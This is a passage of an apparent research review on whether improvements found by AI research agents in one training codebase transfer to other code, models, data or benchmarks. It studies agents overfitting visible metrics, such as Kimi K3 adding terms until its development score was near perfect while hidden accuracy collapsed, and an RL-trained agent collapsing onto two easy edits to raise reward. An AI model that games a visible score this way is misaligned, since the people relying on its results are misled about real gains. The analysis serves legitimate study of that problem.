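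A modification may also fail because nobody retuned the new codebase for it. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the model's weights during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with 0.1, so using AdamW's value would put Lion at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues tested this explanation on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on their first result. The best cut the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed only about 60% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182.

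Model size also affects how much an improvement helps. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the fastest optimisers, including Muon, shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of Muon, so that prediction may not hold for every training setup. Scale also affects which modification is best. The seven that beat Zhao and colleagues' larger baseline ranked very differently than they had at 1.2 billion parameters, although seven single runs are too few to show how unreliable the smaller-scale ranking is.

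Random variation could plausibly explain why small gains disappear, but it can't account for the largest failures. The worst modification Zhao and colleagues tested, Sigmoid Attention, lowered accuracy by 16 points, when the standard deviation between baseline runs was about 0.2. Mistakes in re-implementation are harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the re-implementations, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify HyperConnections because their shared code did not give it access to each layer's input, so its poor result is weak evidence about the original version.

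Sometimes the new codebase already has most of what a modification provides. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) combined several improvements to an older type of language model and found that together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) reports that several common additions brought little or no improvement to the already strong baseline of nanochat, a program for training small language models. Such additions might still be useful in a less advanced codebase. A test on nanochat alone would not distinguish a patch that fails because it is redundant from one that exploits a bug, and both would count as overfitted.

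### A modification that did transfer

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) reports one of the clearest cases of an improvement carrying over to other codebases. The team used an evolutionary search with about 25,000 candidates to modify a Transformer in the Tensor2Tensor codebase. They then moved the resulting design, also called Primer, to two other codebases, T5 and Lingvo, where it kept its advantage under each one's default settings. In a 500-million-parameter T5 model, Primer matched the original design with 4.2 times less computation.

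The search found many changes, which So and colleagues tested individually in Tensor2Tensor and T5. They recommended only the two with the most reliable gains, which were squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small convolution (a filter over neighbouring words) to the attention mechanism. Some of the others helped only in some cases, and one generally made results worse. Testing in two codebases therefore identified the useful changes better than the original search had.

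Zhao and colleagues later compared the first of these changes, the squared activation, with SwiGLU, a stronger alternative than the activation it replaced in Primer. The squared activation gained 0.5 points over SwiGLU at 1.2 billion parameters, which was not significant after correction, and 0.9 points at 3 billion. However, evolutionary search does not always find changes that transfer. The Evolved Transformer, another design found this way, had a higher loss than the baseline in Narang and colleagues' codebase.

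### A rough base rate for patches

As a starting estimate, these results suggest that a patch that looks good in one codebase has between a one in twenty and a one in three chance of producing a detectable gain in another without retuning, depending mostly on how strict the test is. In Narang and colleagues' study, 29% of the variants lowered the final loss, although some needed more parameters or computation. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 32% of the modifications provisionally improved accuracy, 11% passed the correction, and 5% also trained successfully in the larger model.

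When a gain does transfer, it can be much smaller than the original. If an optimiser is claimed to double training speed but makes training only 1.4 times as fast, it keeps 40% of its claimed gain. At 1.1 times, it keeps 10%.

Agents' patches could do better or worse than this base rate. Zhao and colleagues only included modifications that somebody had tested in a model with at least 500 million parameters, whereas an agent rewarded on one small script has no such filter. Many of its patches may also just adjust settings, and the best settings often differ between codebases. But an agent could retune a patch for each new codebase, which these replications mostly did not do. The base rate is best treated as a reason to test an agent's patches elsewhere before relying on them.

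The two replications also can't show whether training has overfitted an agent, because both tested finished modifications and neither involved an agent whose weights changed in response to rewards. A transfer rate measured only after training wouldn't show this either. If a trained agent's patches transfer 30% of the time, the rate could have risen from 10% or fallen from 50% during training.

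## Agent-found improvements tested outside the code they were found in

Those base rates come from changes that people proposed. A few teams have let an agent search for improvements on one target and then tested the results in another setting. Si and colleagues did not do this with their nanoGPT patches. The new setting may be a larger model, fresh data, another benchmark or, very rarely, another codebase, and success in one of these is only weak evidence of success in the others.

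### A larger model in the same codebase

In March 2026 Karpathy ran his autoresearch loop on nanochat, his own training program. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which relays his account, the agent spent about two days on a 12-layer model, tried roughly 700 changes, and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, and they carried over to a 24-layer model, where the "time to GPT-2" fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

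nanochat's documentation defines that measure as the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a score combining 22 evaluations. The test therefore changed the metric as well as the model size. This is a reasonable guard against luck. An agent that picks the best of 700 attempts on one validation set will probably keep a few changes that only looked good by chance, and those shouldn't make a bigger model reach a different target sooner. But the 11% belongs to all 20 changes together, so some of them may do nothing at 24 layers.

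The test used the same code. *Nanochat*, by programmerraja, explains that a single depth setting in nanochat determines the model's size, and the program sets the width, learning rate, batch size and training duration from it. The nanochat leaderboard rules also require an improvement to work across depths. Karpathy designed the program so that findings at one size carry over to another, so the result is less surprising and less informative about unrelated code.

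The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) reports that the agent found a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a lack of regularisation (a restraint on the size of learned weights) on one set of parameters. Both omissions were in the shared code, so fixing them could help at 12 layers and at 24, but not in a codebase without these omissions. Karpathy's two measurements therefore include much the same codebase-specific gain, and their agreement can't show how large it is.

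In posts quoted in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy says he expects the large AI laboratories to have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This would filter out changes that work at only one model size, but not changes that work only in the laboratory's own code. A laboratory with a single training codebase might not mind, since a codebase-specific gain still saves it money. But such a gain is a problem for anyone who wants to publish the change or treats it as evidence that the agent is good at research.

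Hardware can matter too, because autoresearch gives every experiment the same amount of time. The New Guard's *karpathy autoresearch rtx5090* describes 127 experiments on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that Karpathy's setup assumes. Only changes that made the model faster helped, and more sophisticated techniques made the results worse. This separate search did not re-test Karpathy's 20 changes, so it only suggests that some of them would fail on a slower machine.

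### Changes that moved between codebases

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Zhao and colleagues turned into a benchmark, has produced changes that carried over to other code. People rather than agents found these changes, but the competition resembles an agent's search because contributors make many attempts to improve one script on one number, the time it takes to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100 GPUs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and, after a pause, to 2 minutes 20 seconds in the three months from July. Many of the changes behind that last cut had not appeared outside modded-nanogpt, the competition's shared codebase, so it was unknown whether they were general.

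Some earlier improvements did transfer to another codebase. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many of the improvements he had recently merged into nanochat originated in modded-nanogpt. With them, nanochat could beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours. He doesn't give the gain from each change or list the ones that failed, so the post shows that transfer happens but not how often. The two codebases are also closely related, since both grew out of small GPT-2-style training programs that Karpathy wrote.

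Muon, one of the changes behind the 3-minute record, has spread further beyond the speedrun than the others. It beat a properly tuned AdamW in Wen and colleagues' code, though by less as the models grew, and the developers of Kimi K2 used a variant of it, so its gain is at least partly general. But the speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, close to the size at which Wen and colleagues measured Muon's largest advantage. A competitor who judged Muon by the speedrun alone would therefore have overestimated its advantage at a billion parameters.

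For a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt. The agent implemented several architecture changes in nanochat, only some of which helped, and the time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. These changes were tested in a different implementation from the one they were found in, but people had found them. The agent rewrote them for nanochat and discarded the ones that failed there.

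### New seeds, new questions and new benchmarks

Arbor, the system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, has had the widest range of tests. A coordinating agent keeps a tree of hypotheses about how to improve a program, and other agents test each hypothesis in a separate copy of the code, using a development set for feedback. When a candidate looks good, the coordinator runs it on a held-out set and adopts it only if it beats the current best version on that set.

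The table compares the gain on the development set with the gain in a second test. A harness is the program that controls a language model's input and which tools the model can use.

| What Arbor improved | What changed in the second test | Gain in development | Gain in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser for the nanoGPT script | Random seeds | 100 fewer steps | 87.5 fewer steps |
| Karpathy's autoresearch script | Random seeds | 0.067 lower loss | 0.070 lower loss |
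| Harness for terminal tasks | Tasks from the same benchmark | 13.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Harness for web search | Questions from the same benchmark | 20.0 points | 22.3 points |
| Harness for web search | Benchmark (HLE) | 20.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Harness for web search | Benchmark (DeepSearchQA) | 20.0 points | 8.0 points |

The first two rows are a weak test, because new seeds only guard against a lucky run. Arbor tuned the search harness on 50 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and the harness's accuracy on 300 other BrowseComp questions rose from 45.33% to 67.67%. Arbor had consulted those 300 questions when deciding which versions to adopt, but this probably explains little of the gain. Chance moves accuracy on 300 questions by about 3 points, so picking the best of 20 equally good candidates, one for each cycle Arbor had, would add only about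 5 of the 22 points gained.

The researchers then froze the harness and ran it on HLE, a set of difficult academic questions, and on DeepSearchQA, another benchmark for search agents. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on HLE and from 61% to 69% on DeepSearchQA. These gains are around a third of the BrowseComp gain, though points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. The DeepSearchQA result is uncertain because each of its two scores has a spread of more than 6 points, nearly as large as the gain. The paper gives no spread for HLE.

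Arbor's notes on the search give some idea of why part of the gain carried over. The early versions of the harness checked answers more strictly. Some of their improvement came from tidying the form of the answer, which may help only with a particular scorer. Stricter checking also couldn't help when the harness had never found the correct answer. The final version runs several independent searches and picks the answer whose evidence satisfies most of the question's conditions. This method isn't specific to BrowseComp, but it might still add little to another team's harness, because the starting point here was deliberately minimal and many harnesses may already run several searches.

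The clearest failure to generalize was on the terminal tasks. Claude Code, which the researchers ran for comparison, improved the terminal harness from 21 to 27 of the 36 development tasks but only from 37 to 38 of the 53 held-out ones. Arbor's version solved 26 development tasks and 41 held-out ones, so a developer who saw only the development scores would have preferred Claude Code's. But Arbor had an advantage because it could use the held-out tasks to reject candidates and Claude Code could not. A fair comparison would need a third set of tasks that neither system had used.

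### New recordings of the same kind

The second study by Askarbekuly and colleagues changed only the data. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts at the verse-finding program. The agents could measure their progress on 151 recordings, and the researchers tested the finished programs on 107 others from the same messaging bot. The score adds up three kinds of error: finding the wrong verses, splitting the text in the wrong place, and failing to reject speech that isn't recitation. Lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

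| Run | Experiments | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's average gap between training and held-out error was 0.231, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code. Almost all of that difference comes from one recording. Only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitation, so when Codex's second program wrongly accepted one of them, the mistake added 0.5 to the score. Without the rejection error, Codex's average gap is 0.065, not much larger than Claude Code's.

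The three Codex runs also suggest that much of the later tuning was wasted. After 20 experiments, the first run's training error was a sixth of the second run's, but the two programs were almost equally good at finding and splitting verses in new recordings. The extra tuning did no harm, however. Because Codex had memorised answers in their first study, the researchers predicted that its programs would transfer badly, but the general part of them transferred best.

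A small gap between training and held-out performance did not guarantee good programs either. A collaborator ran a third agent, Cursor, on the same task. In all three runs, its programs did better on the held-out recordings than on the training ones, but they were still the worst of any agent's, probably because Cursor stopped after five to nine experiments.

The best program has replaced a hand-built one in the app that supplied the recordings. On recordings the agent had never seen, its error was 0.079 and the old program's was 0.760, although 0.5 of the latter again came from one wrongly accepted recording. Even without that 0.5, the new program's error was about a third of the old one's, which is a large improvement. But this was a fairly easy test, because the recordings came from the same app and transcription system, and the researchers split them by recording rather than by speaker.

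### When more tuning makes the result worse

Extra tuning can be harmful. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of related problems, with half an hour for each. In one of them, the language model Kimi K3 had to find a formula that explained noisy data. The researchers scored formulas by R², where 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse. The hidden test included inputs outside the range the agent had seen.

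After about seven minutes, Kimi K3 had a formula built around the sine of the product of two variables. It scored 0.961 on the development data and, as the researchers found afterwards, 0.593 on the hidden data. The agent then added quadratic, trigonometric and absolute-value terms until the development score reached 0.99979. It submitted that version immediately, but the score on the hidden data was −1.354.

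Something similar happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in a forecasting problem about electricity transformers. Its second model had an error of 0.453 on the development data and 0.545 on the hidden data. Further tuning cut the development error by 8%, to 0.417, but nearly doubled the hidden error, to 1.049. The agent had refitted everything for the new series and checked its models on a later stretch of data than it had trained them on, but that stretch wasn't different enough from the rest to expose the problem.

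Qin and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate failures, so they aren't evidence of how common such failures are. In each case the agent had little warning, because every step towards the worse result improved the score it could see. Keeping the earlier, simpler candidate and testing it alongside the later one on data from a different range would have caught the first failure.

The study's main experiment tested whether agents benefit from earlier problems in a series. Each agent worked through the problems twice, once keeping its files and conversation history and once starting afresh on every problem. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents that kept their history led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because they had a working solution sooner. By the deadline, their lead in the best solution found was 1.2 points. Keeping history substantially improved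 the final submissions of only one of the five agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 7.6 points. The other four agents' scores changed by less than a point in either direction.

A smaller experiment, with only four forecasting problems for each agent, tried to separate the effect of the lessons in an agent's notes from the effect of having notes at all. Sonnet's final results were 14.7 points better with notes from related problems than with no notes, but notes from unrelated problems helped by 14.9 points, so the lessons themselves seem to have contributed little. The lessons hurt in one case, where Sonnet's notes recommended a particular kind of forecasting model. It ended with an error of 0.588, compared with 0.543 when its notes were about other problems and it searched more widely.

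### Choosing training data for other models

In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to improve a small language model by choosing its training data instead of changing code. The agent searches a public library for datasets and uses them to train a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters. After each of five rounds, it sees the model's wrong answers and scores on five feedback benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. The training procedure stays fixed apart from a few settings. The researchers then test the models on questions the agent never saw.

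The held-out results are for the version with the best feedback score from each run, averaged over three base models and five subjects. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 gained 2.3 points over the untrained starting models, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6. CheetahClaw, a third agent, lost 0.3. Claude Code's gain varied by base model, from about 5.3 points on Ministral 3 to 1.6 on Qwen3 and roughly zero on Olmo 3.

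Four of the five held-out sets are other questions from the feedback benchmark, so only the code test uses a different benchmark. Wang and colleagues plot one run by Codex on Qwen3 in which the feedback and held-out scores moved in the same direction. On code, the feedback gain stayed below 3 points while the held-out gain reached 11. A single run is a poor guide here, even though this one looks like the opposite of overfitting. Averaged over three training seeds, the version of Qwen3 with the best feedback score did 1.2 points worse than the starting model on held-out code, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

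The biggest held-out improvement may also be narrower than it appears. Claude Code raised Ministral 3's medical score from 23.65% to 38.46%, but part of the gain came from learning the answer format, because the base model often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option. Learning the format helps on any multiple-choice test, held-out or not, but it doesn't help a model that already uses that format, just as a bug fix doesn't help a script without the bug.

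The agents also seem to have had habits that didn't depend on the model they were training. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets both used divided by the number either used. The average overlap was 0.24 for two runs by the same agent and 0.07 for runs by different agents. An agent's runs overlapped about as much on different base models (0.25) as on the same one (0.23). In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent chose its training data without opening a full entry. These habits resemble the policy that doubles the learning rate whatever the script contains, and the agents had them without any training on this task.

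### Same implementation, same agent

None of these studies rebuilt an agent-discovered change in an independent implementation. Arbor's harness was tested on new benchmarks with its code frozen, the Quran programs on new recordings, and Karpathy's 20 changes on a larger model inside nanochat. The changes that did move between codebases, such as Muon and the ones borrowed from modded-nanogpt, were discovered by humans. Primer, which came from an evolutionary search, is still the best evidence that an automated search can find a general improvement to training code.

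Agents' patches often keep most of their gain with new seeds or new data of the same kind, and Arbor's harness kept around a third of its gain on other benchmarks. Patches can also lose nearly all of their gain when the agent has tuned against a few dozen tasks or a narrow range of inputs. These results don't give a transfer rate for new code, so the human base rate remains the better guess.

The agents' own weights didn't change either. Qin and colleagues say so, and Wang and colleagues trained only the small models the agents were trying to improve. The other studies used existing models without further training. When Kimi K3 spoiled its formula, the damage was limited to that formula and any notes the agent kept, and a new session would start from the same model. A reward that updated the weights could have reinforced the habit of adding terms until the visible score was nearly perfect,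 and the model would then carry that habit into later problems.

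## Reinforcement learning on one codebase

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change an agent's weights, in one run on the nanoGPT script and another on the mathematics program. This is the most direct experiment so far on whether rewards from a single codebase produce an overfitted agent, but it leaves the main question open.

### How the training worked

The agent was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Each main run used a single fixed prompt containing the starting code. At each step, the agent wrote 128 ideas for the nanoGPT script or 256 for the mathematics program. It reasoned before writing each idea, but only the idea was tested.

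An automated executor coded each idea, ran the patched program when GPUs became free and returned the score. Training changed only the model that proposed ideas, so the agent could not learn how to code them.

In the mathematics environment, the starting code uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems. The agent's reward is the highest accuracy the patched program reaches on validation problems within a fixed time. Si and colleagues also trained the agent with GRPO, so it was learning by the same method it was trying to improve.

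### Higher average rewards, but no better ideas

| Environment | Training steps | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Reward for the unmodified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| nanoGPT | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average reward rose by more than a quarter in both environments but finished well below the reward for the unmodified program. An agent that proposed only harmless changes, such as rewording a comment, would have scored higher than the trained agent.

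Crashed runs earn 0, so fewer crashes could account for the whole increase in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246. If every nanoGPT patch that ran had scored exactly as well as the unmodified script, those averages would mean that the share of patches that ran rose from 63% to 80%. Better patches could account for very little of the increase. If 63% of the patches had run throughout, and all of those had gone from matching the unmodified script to matching the best patch from the evolutionary search, the average would have risen only from 0.194 to 0.201.

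Some of the increase may also have come from avoiding patches that ran but made the loss worse. In the evolutionary search, GPT-5's changes to the nanoGPT algorithm had an average loss of 3.894, compared with 3.255 for the unmodified script. An agent that stopped proposing such changes would raise its average reward even if it never beat the starting code. Si and colleagues also report the nanoGPT result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are the reciprocals of average rewards that include crashes, so they exaggerate how much the working patches improved.

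The highest reward at each step fluctuated without a clear trend. On nanoGPT, the agent had little incentive to look for better patches. In a group where 80% of patches score 0.307 and the rest crash, GRPO gives a crash an advantage of −2.0 and a harmless patch 0.50. The best patch from the search would get only 0.59.

Rewards vary much more in mathematics. If 71% of patches run and match the starting code, a harmless patch has an advantage of 0.63 and one that reaches 69.4% accuracy has an advantage of 1.62. The maximum stayed flat in mathematics too, so weak incentives can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the agent almost never proposed a patch that good, and training can only reinforce ideas the agent proposes.

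### Convergence on two edits

Before reinforcement learning, 51 of the agent's 128 ideas for nanoGPT were one of two edits, and by step 68, 119 were. One edit replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar method of rescaling the signals inside the network. The other keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and uses that average for evaluation. Both are easy to code and unlikely to crash.

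The agent's reasoning also became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. During the first 20 steps, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to code, so the agent gets more reward when it reasons less.

How complex an idea can be depends on the executor, the model that codes it. In a separate test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics program to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of them to run. An agent trained with the weaker executor might learn to avoid ideas that a better one could handle. It would then have overfitted to the executor instead of the codebase, and training it on more codebases with the same executor wouldn't solve the problem.

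Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the mathematics environment. They added results from the previous step to the prompt, gave a bonus for longer output, and penalised ideas that resembled those of the previous step. None brought a clear gain in the early steps, so the researchers stopped the runs. The length bonus kept the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise. The bonus could be as large as 0.3, about as much as the agent was earning for accuracy, so the agent could earn substantial reward just by writing more. The similarity penalty looks more promising, because the ideas stayed varied and the reward still rose, though not markedly faster than before.

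### What search found in the same code

Evolutionary search did far better on the same code, finding patches that clearly beat the unmodified program in both environments. Each search tested only 500 ideas for mathematics or 800 for nanoGPT, while training tested about 10,000 and 8,700. But the searches used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are much stronger models than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the difference can't be attributed to the method. Only the searches with Opus kept finding better patches, while those with the other two models levelled off early.

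Sonnet's winning mathematics patch consisted largely of hyperparameter changes. It used the bare form of reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, and Sonnet spent the rest of the search tuning hyperparameters around it. A language model that sorted the ideas classed 41% of Sonnet's as hyperparameter changes, including the one that reached 69.4%. Opus and GPT-5 rarely proposed such changes and got no higher than 61.6%. Because the best hyperparameters often differ between codebases, this patch is more likely to be overfitted than either of the trained agent's two favourite edits.

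Another of Sonnet's ideas closely resembled a recently published method that gives a model a bonus when its answers differ from one another. Sonnet's version cut accuracy in this program to 19.2%, less than half that of the unmodified code. That version may have been poor, but the result fits the earlier finding that published improvements often fail in other codebases.

The best nanoGPT patch from the search, which came from Opus, combined architecture changes, tuned settings and weight averaging. It included one of the two edits that the trained agent kept repeating.

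### Whether the agent overfitted

Si and colleagues trained an agent on one codebase, and its average performance there improved. They never ran it on any other code, so nobody knows whether it overfitted.

Loss of variety is a separate fault from overfitting, so it isn't evidence of overfitting. An agent that proposes averaging the weights of every model it sees has no variety, yet its one idea would help in many codebases. Another agent might propose hundreds of different edits that all exploit quirks of a single script.

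Of the agent's two edits, weight averaging would probably carry over better. It is a general technique that could help in many scripts that don't already use it. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm would probably do nothing or a little harm, since adopting RMSNorm slightly lowered the loss in Narang and colleagues' replication. That edit also doesn't apply to code without RMSNorm.

It is also unclear whether the trained agent still read the code or would propose these two edits for any script. An image classifier that doesn't use RMSNorm would be a good test, because an agent that had stopped reading the code would still try to replace RMSNorm.

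Training probably ended too early for the agent to overfit severely to the nanoGPT script, since about a fifth of its patches may still have been crashing at the end. The agent more plausibly learned to prefer simple edits, and that preference could well carry over to other code, where it might help or hurt.

### Training on one mathematics problem

The best evidence against the worry comes from mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the final cube root. They filled each training batch with copies of the problem and rewarded the model for giving the listed answer, 12.8. (The exact answer is closer to 12.7.)

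Reinforcement learning on one well-chosen problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result. Training on one geometry problem also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

Overfitting came late and did little harm. Within 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps after that. Much later, its answers to the sail problem filled with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to other problems remained readable, and it still got 74% of MATH500 right.

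However, a large part of the gain didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to make its output more varied, MATH500 accuracy still rose to 63.4%. The untrained model sometimes produced no final answer, and for some training problems most of the improvement may have come from fixing the format. Including the reward did increase the gain across six mathematics benchmarks, from 7.4 points to 18.1. Training on the sail problem helped a model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, much less, with a gain of only 1.5 points.

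### Why research code might be different

Si and colleagues compare their set-up to this one, and in both the model seems to have learned to produce valid output. A mathematics model that learns to format its answers correctly can score well with skills it already has, but a research agent whose patches stop crashing has only got back to the level of the starting code.

Once the model solves the sail problem on every attempt, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. Reinforcement learning on a training script rarely reaches that point, because some small edit can nearly always lower the loss a little further, whether or not it would help anywhere else.

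In one experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the listed answer to 4, which was wrong, and the model learned to give it. Its accuracy on MATH500 reached 57.0%, compared with 65.4% in the same training without any reward for answers, so rewarding one wrong answer apparently reduced the model's general ability. A bug in a reference implementation could have a similar effect, since it can lead training to reward an edit that would be a mistake in sound code.

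Wang and colleagues could also train for far longer because each attempt took much less compute. Their model made 1,024 attempts per step, so it had made over a million before it visibly overfitted. Si and colleagues' agent had lost most of its variety after fewer than 9,000 attempts on nanoGPT. Wang and colleagues' model also came to recheck its work more often on test problems, whereas the research agent reasoned less and less, and so was losing the skill that transfers if that skill is careful reasoning.

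Results from other domains are mixed. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), reinforcement learning on a single task, such as mathematics or logic, raised accuracy on that task by 6.8 points on average and on untrained tasks by 2.3. Imitation training raised accuracy on the target task by 4.0 points but lowered it on the others by 5.1. In *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual puzzles and games, narrow training often made models worse at other tasks because they learned a "default strategy" that was wrong there. Transfer was weakest in games with several turns. Most research agents also work over many turns, so those games may be a better guide to them than single-answer mathematics problems.

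### A separate model for each Kaggle competition

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* used 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from 75 past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on each task until its reward stopped rising, which generally took one to three days. They did not test whether any of the 12 trained models improved on another competition. They list training one agent on several tasks, and testing it on new ones, as future work.

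The trained models had the best scores in the comparison on 8 of the 12 tasks, and on average they did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extra training. But the reward and the final scores both came from each competition's test data, and the researchers took the best of 128 attempts for the final scores. The results are good evidence that a small model can become very good at one task, but not that it has general research skill. Part of the advantage may come from fitting the test data.

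Because these agents write their own programs from scratch, they can't overfit to a reference implementation the way an agent trained on the nanoGPT script can. They still drifted towards weak solutions. Many programs ran in parallel, and the quick ones finished more often, so they had more influence on training. In one text-classification task, the agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. After the researchers gave slower programs more weight in each update, the score rose to 0.663, although the agent's programs still tended to get faster over time.

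Si and colleagues gave every nanoGPT run the same 25 minutes, so speed doesn't explain their agent's preference for simple edits. But in both studies the training procedure favoured simple solutions for reasons unrelated to quirks of the code, so varying the codebase wouldn't remove those reasons.

### Later experiments with stronger models

Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are weak by current standards, and a stronger model might learn more from the same rewards. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to language-model training. They used 40 tasks from eight model families, including nanochat, and tested the agent on ten others. They estimate that running every proposal in a typical training run would cost over $16 million, so they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict how much each proposal would help, based on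 the results of 100 to 200 real experiments.

In the final test, they actually ran the agent's proposals. On held-out tasks with ordinary language models, the untrained agent's average proposal increased prediction error by 0.0079 bits per byte of text, while the trained agent's reduced it by 0.0171. The agent made four proposals each time, and training raised the average gain from the best of the four from 0.0114 to 0.0234. Unlike Si and colleagues' agent, this one improved its best ideas as well as its average.

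Lin and colleagues also trained an agent without tasks from one family, Qwen3, then tested it on that family. Its average gain was 0.0537, compared with 0.0035 before training. This is encouraging, but a family here means a type of model and its training recipe, so this is a weaker test than one on independently written code. Cai and colleagues' agents, which learned by imitation from many generated tasks, also improved on codebases unlike those they trained on.

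The number of training tasks is only one possible reason for the better results. Lin and colleagues' model was stronger, and their reward included a bonus for unusual ideas and ranked repeated ideas below new ones. They didn't train the same model on a single task, which would have shown how much the variety of tasks contributed.

The bonus alone was probably not enough to prevent a collapse. In one version of the experiment, GPT-6 Sol had only the first 100 results, and it wrongly predicted that an optimiser change would help nanochat. Even with the bonus, that change grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's nanochat proposals. In the main version, the researchers periodically ran the proposals with the highest predictions and gave GPT-6 Sol the real results. That change's share then fell to 8%.

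An agent can also learn from earlier experiments by reading their results, without changing its weights. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this by having language models predict which proposals were worth running. Results from the same environment increased the best gain by 15.8%, and results from other environments increased it by 11.6%, so most of the benefit carried over. Lin and colleagues found much less transfer when models had to write the proposals themselves. On the unseen Qwen3 family, reading results from other families helped far less than training on those families. It raised GPT-6 Sol's average gain only from 0.0202 to 0.0216 and didn't help the untrained Qwen3.8-27B at all.

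## Software agents trained on one repository or on many

Researchers who build bug-fixing agents have made the kind of comparison that Lin and colleagues left out, but with software repositories instead of research tasks. A repository holds the code, tests and history of one software project. The standard test for these agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects. The agent reads an issue, explores the code and writes a patch. It solves the issue if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks.

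### Training on SymPy alone

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) creates training tasks by adding bugs to working code, for example by deleting a condition or changing an operator. It keeps a bug if at least one test then fails, and a language model writes a realistic issue for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to fix the bugs, and smaller models train by imitating its successful attempts. The full collection has about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench.

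To train a specialist, Yang and colleagues used SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library that appears in SWE-bench, as it stood just before 2022. They collected 700 successful attempts to fix bugs in that version and tested on 22 later SymPy issues. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 21.2% of these issues after training on the SymPy attempts alone, and 13.6% after training on 700 attempts from 100 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter model had already been trained on more than 100 repositories, and further training on the SymPy attempts raised its score on the same issues from 33.3% to 42.4%.

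Each of these gains amounts to about two issues. With only 22 issues, a score has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, although testing both models on the same issues makes the comparison between them somewhat less uncertain. Specialisation probably helped on SymPy, since both comparisons favour the specialist, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

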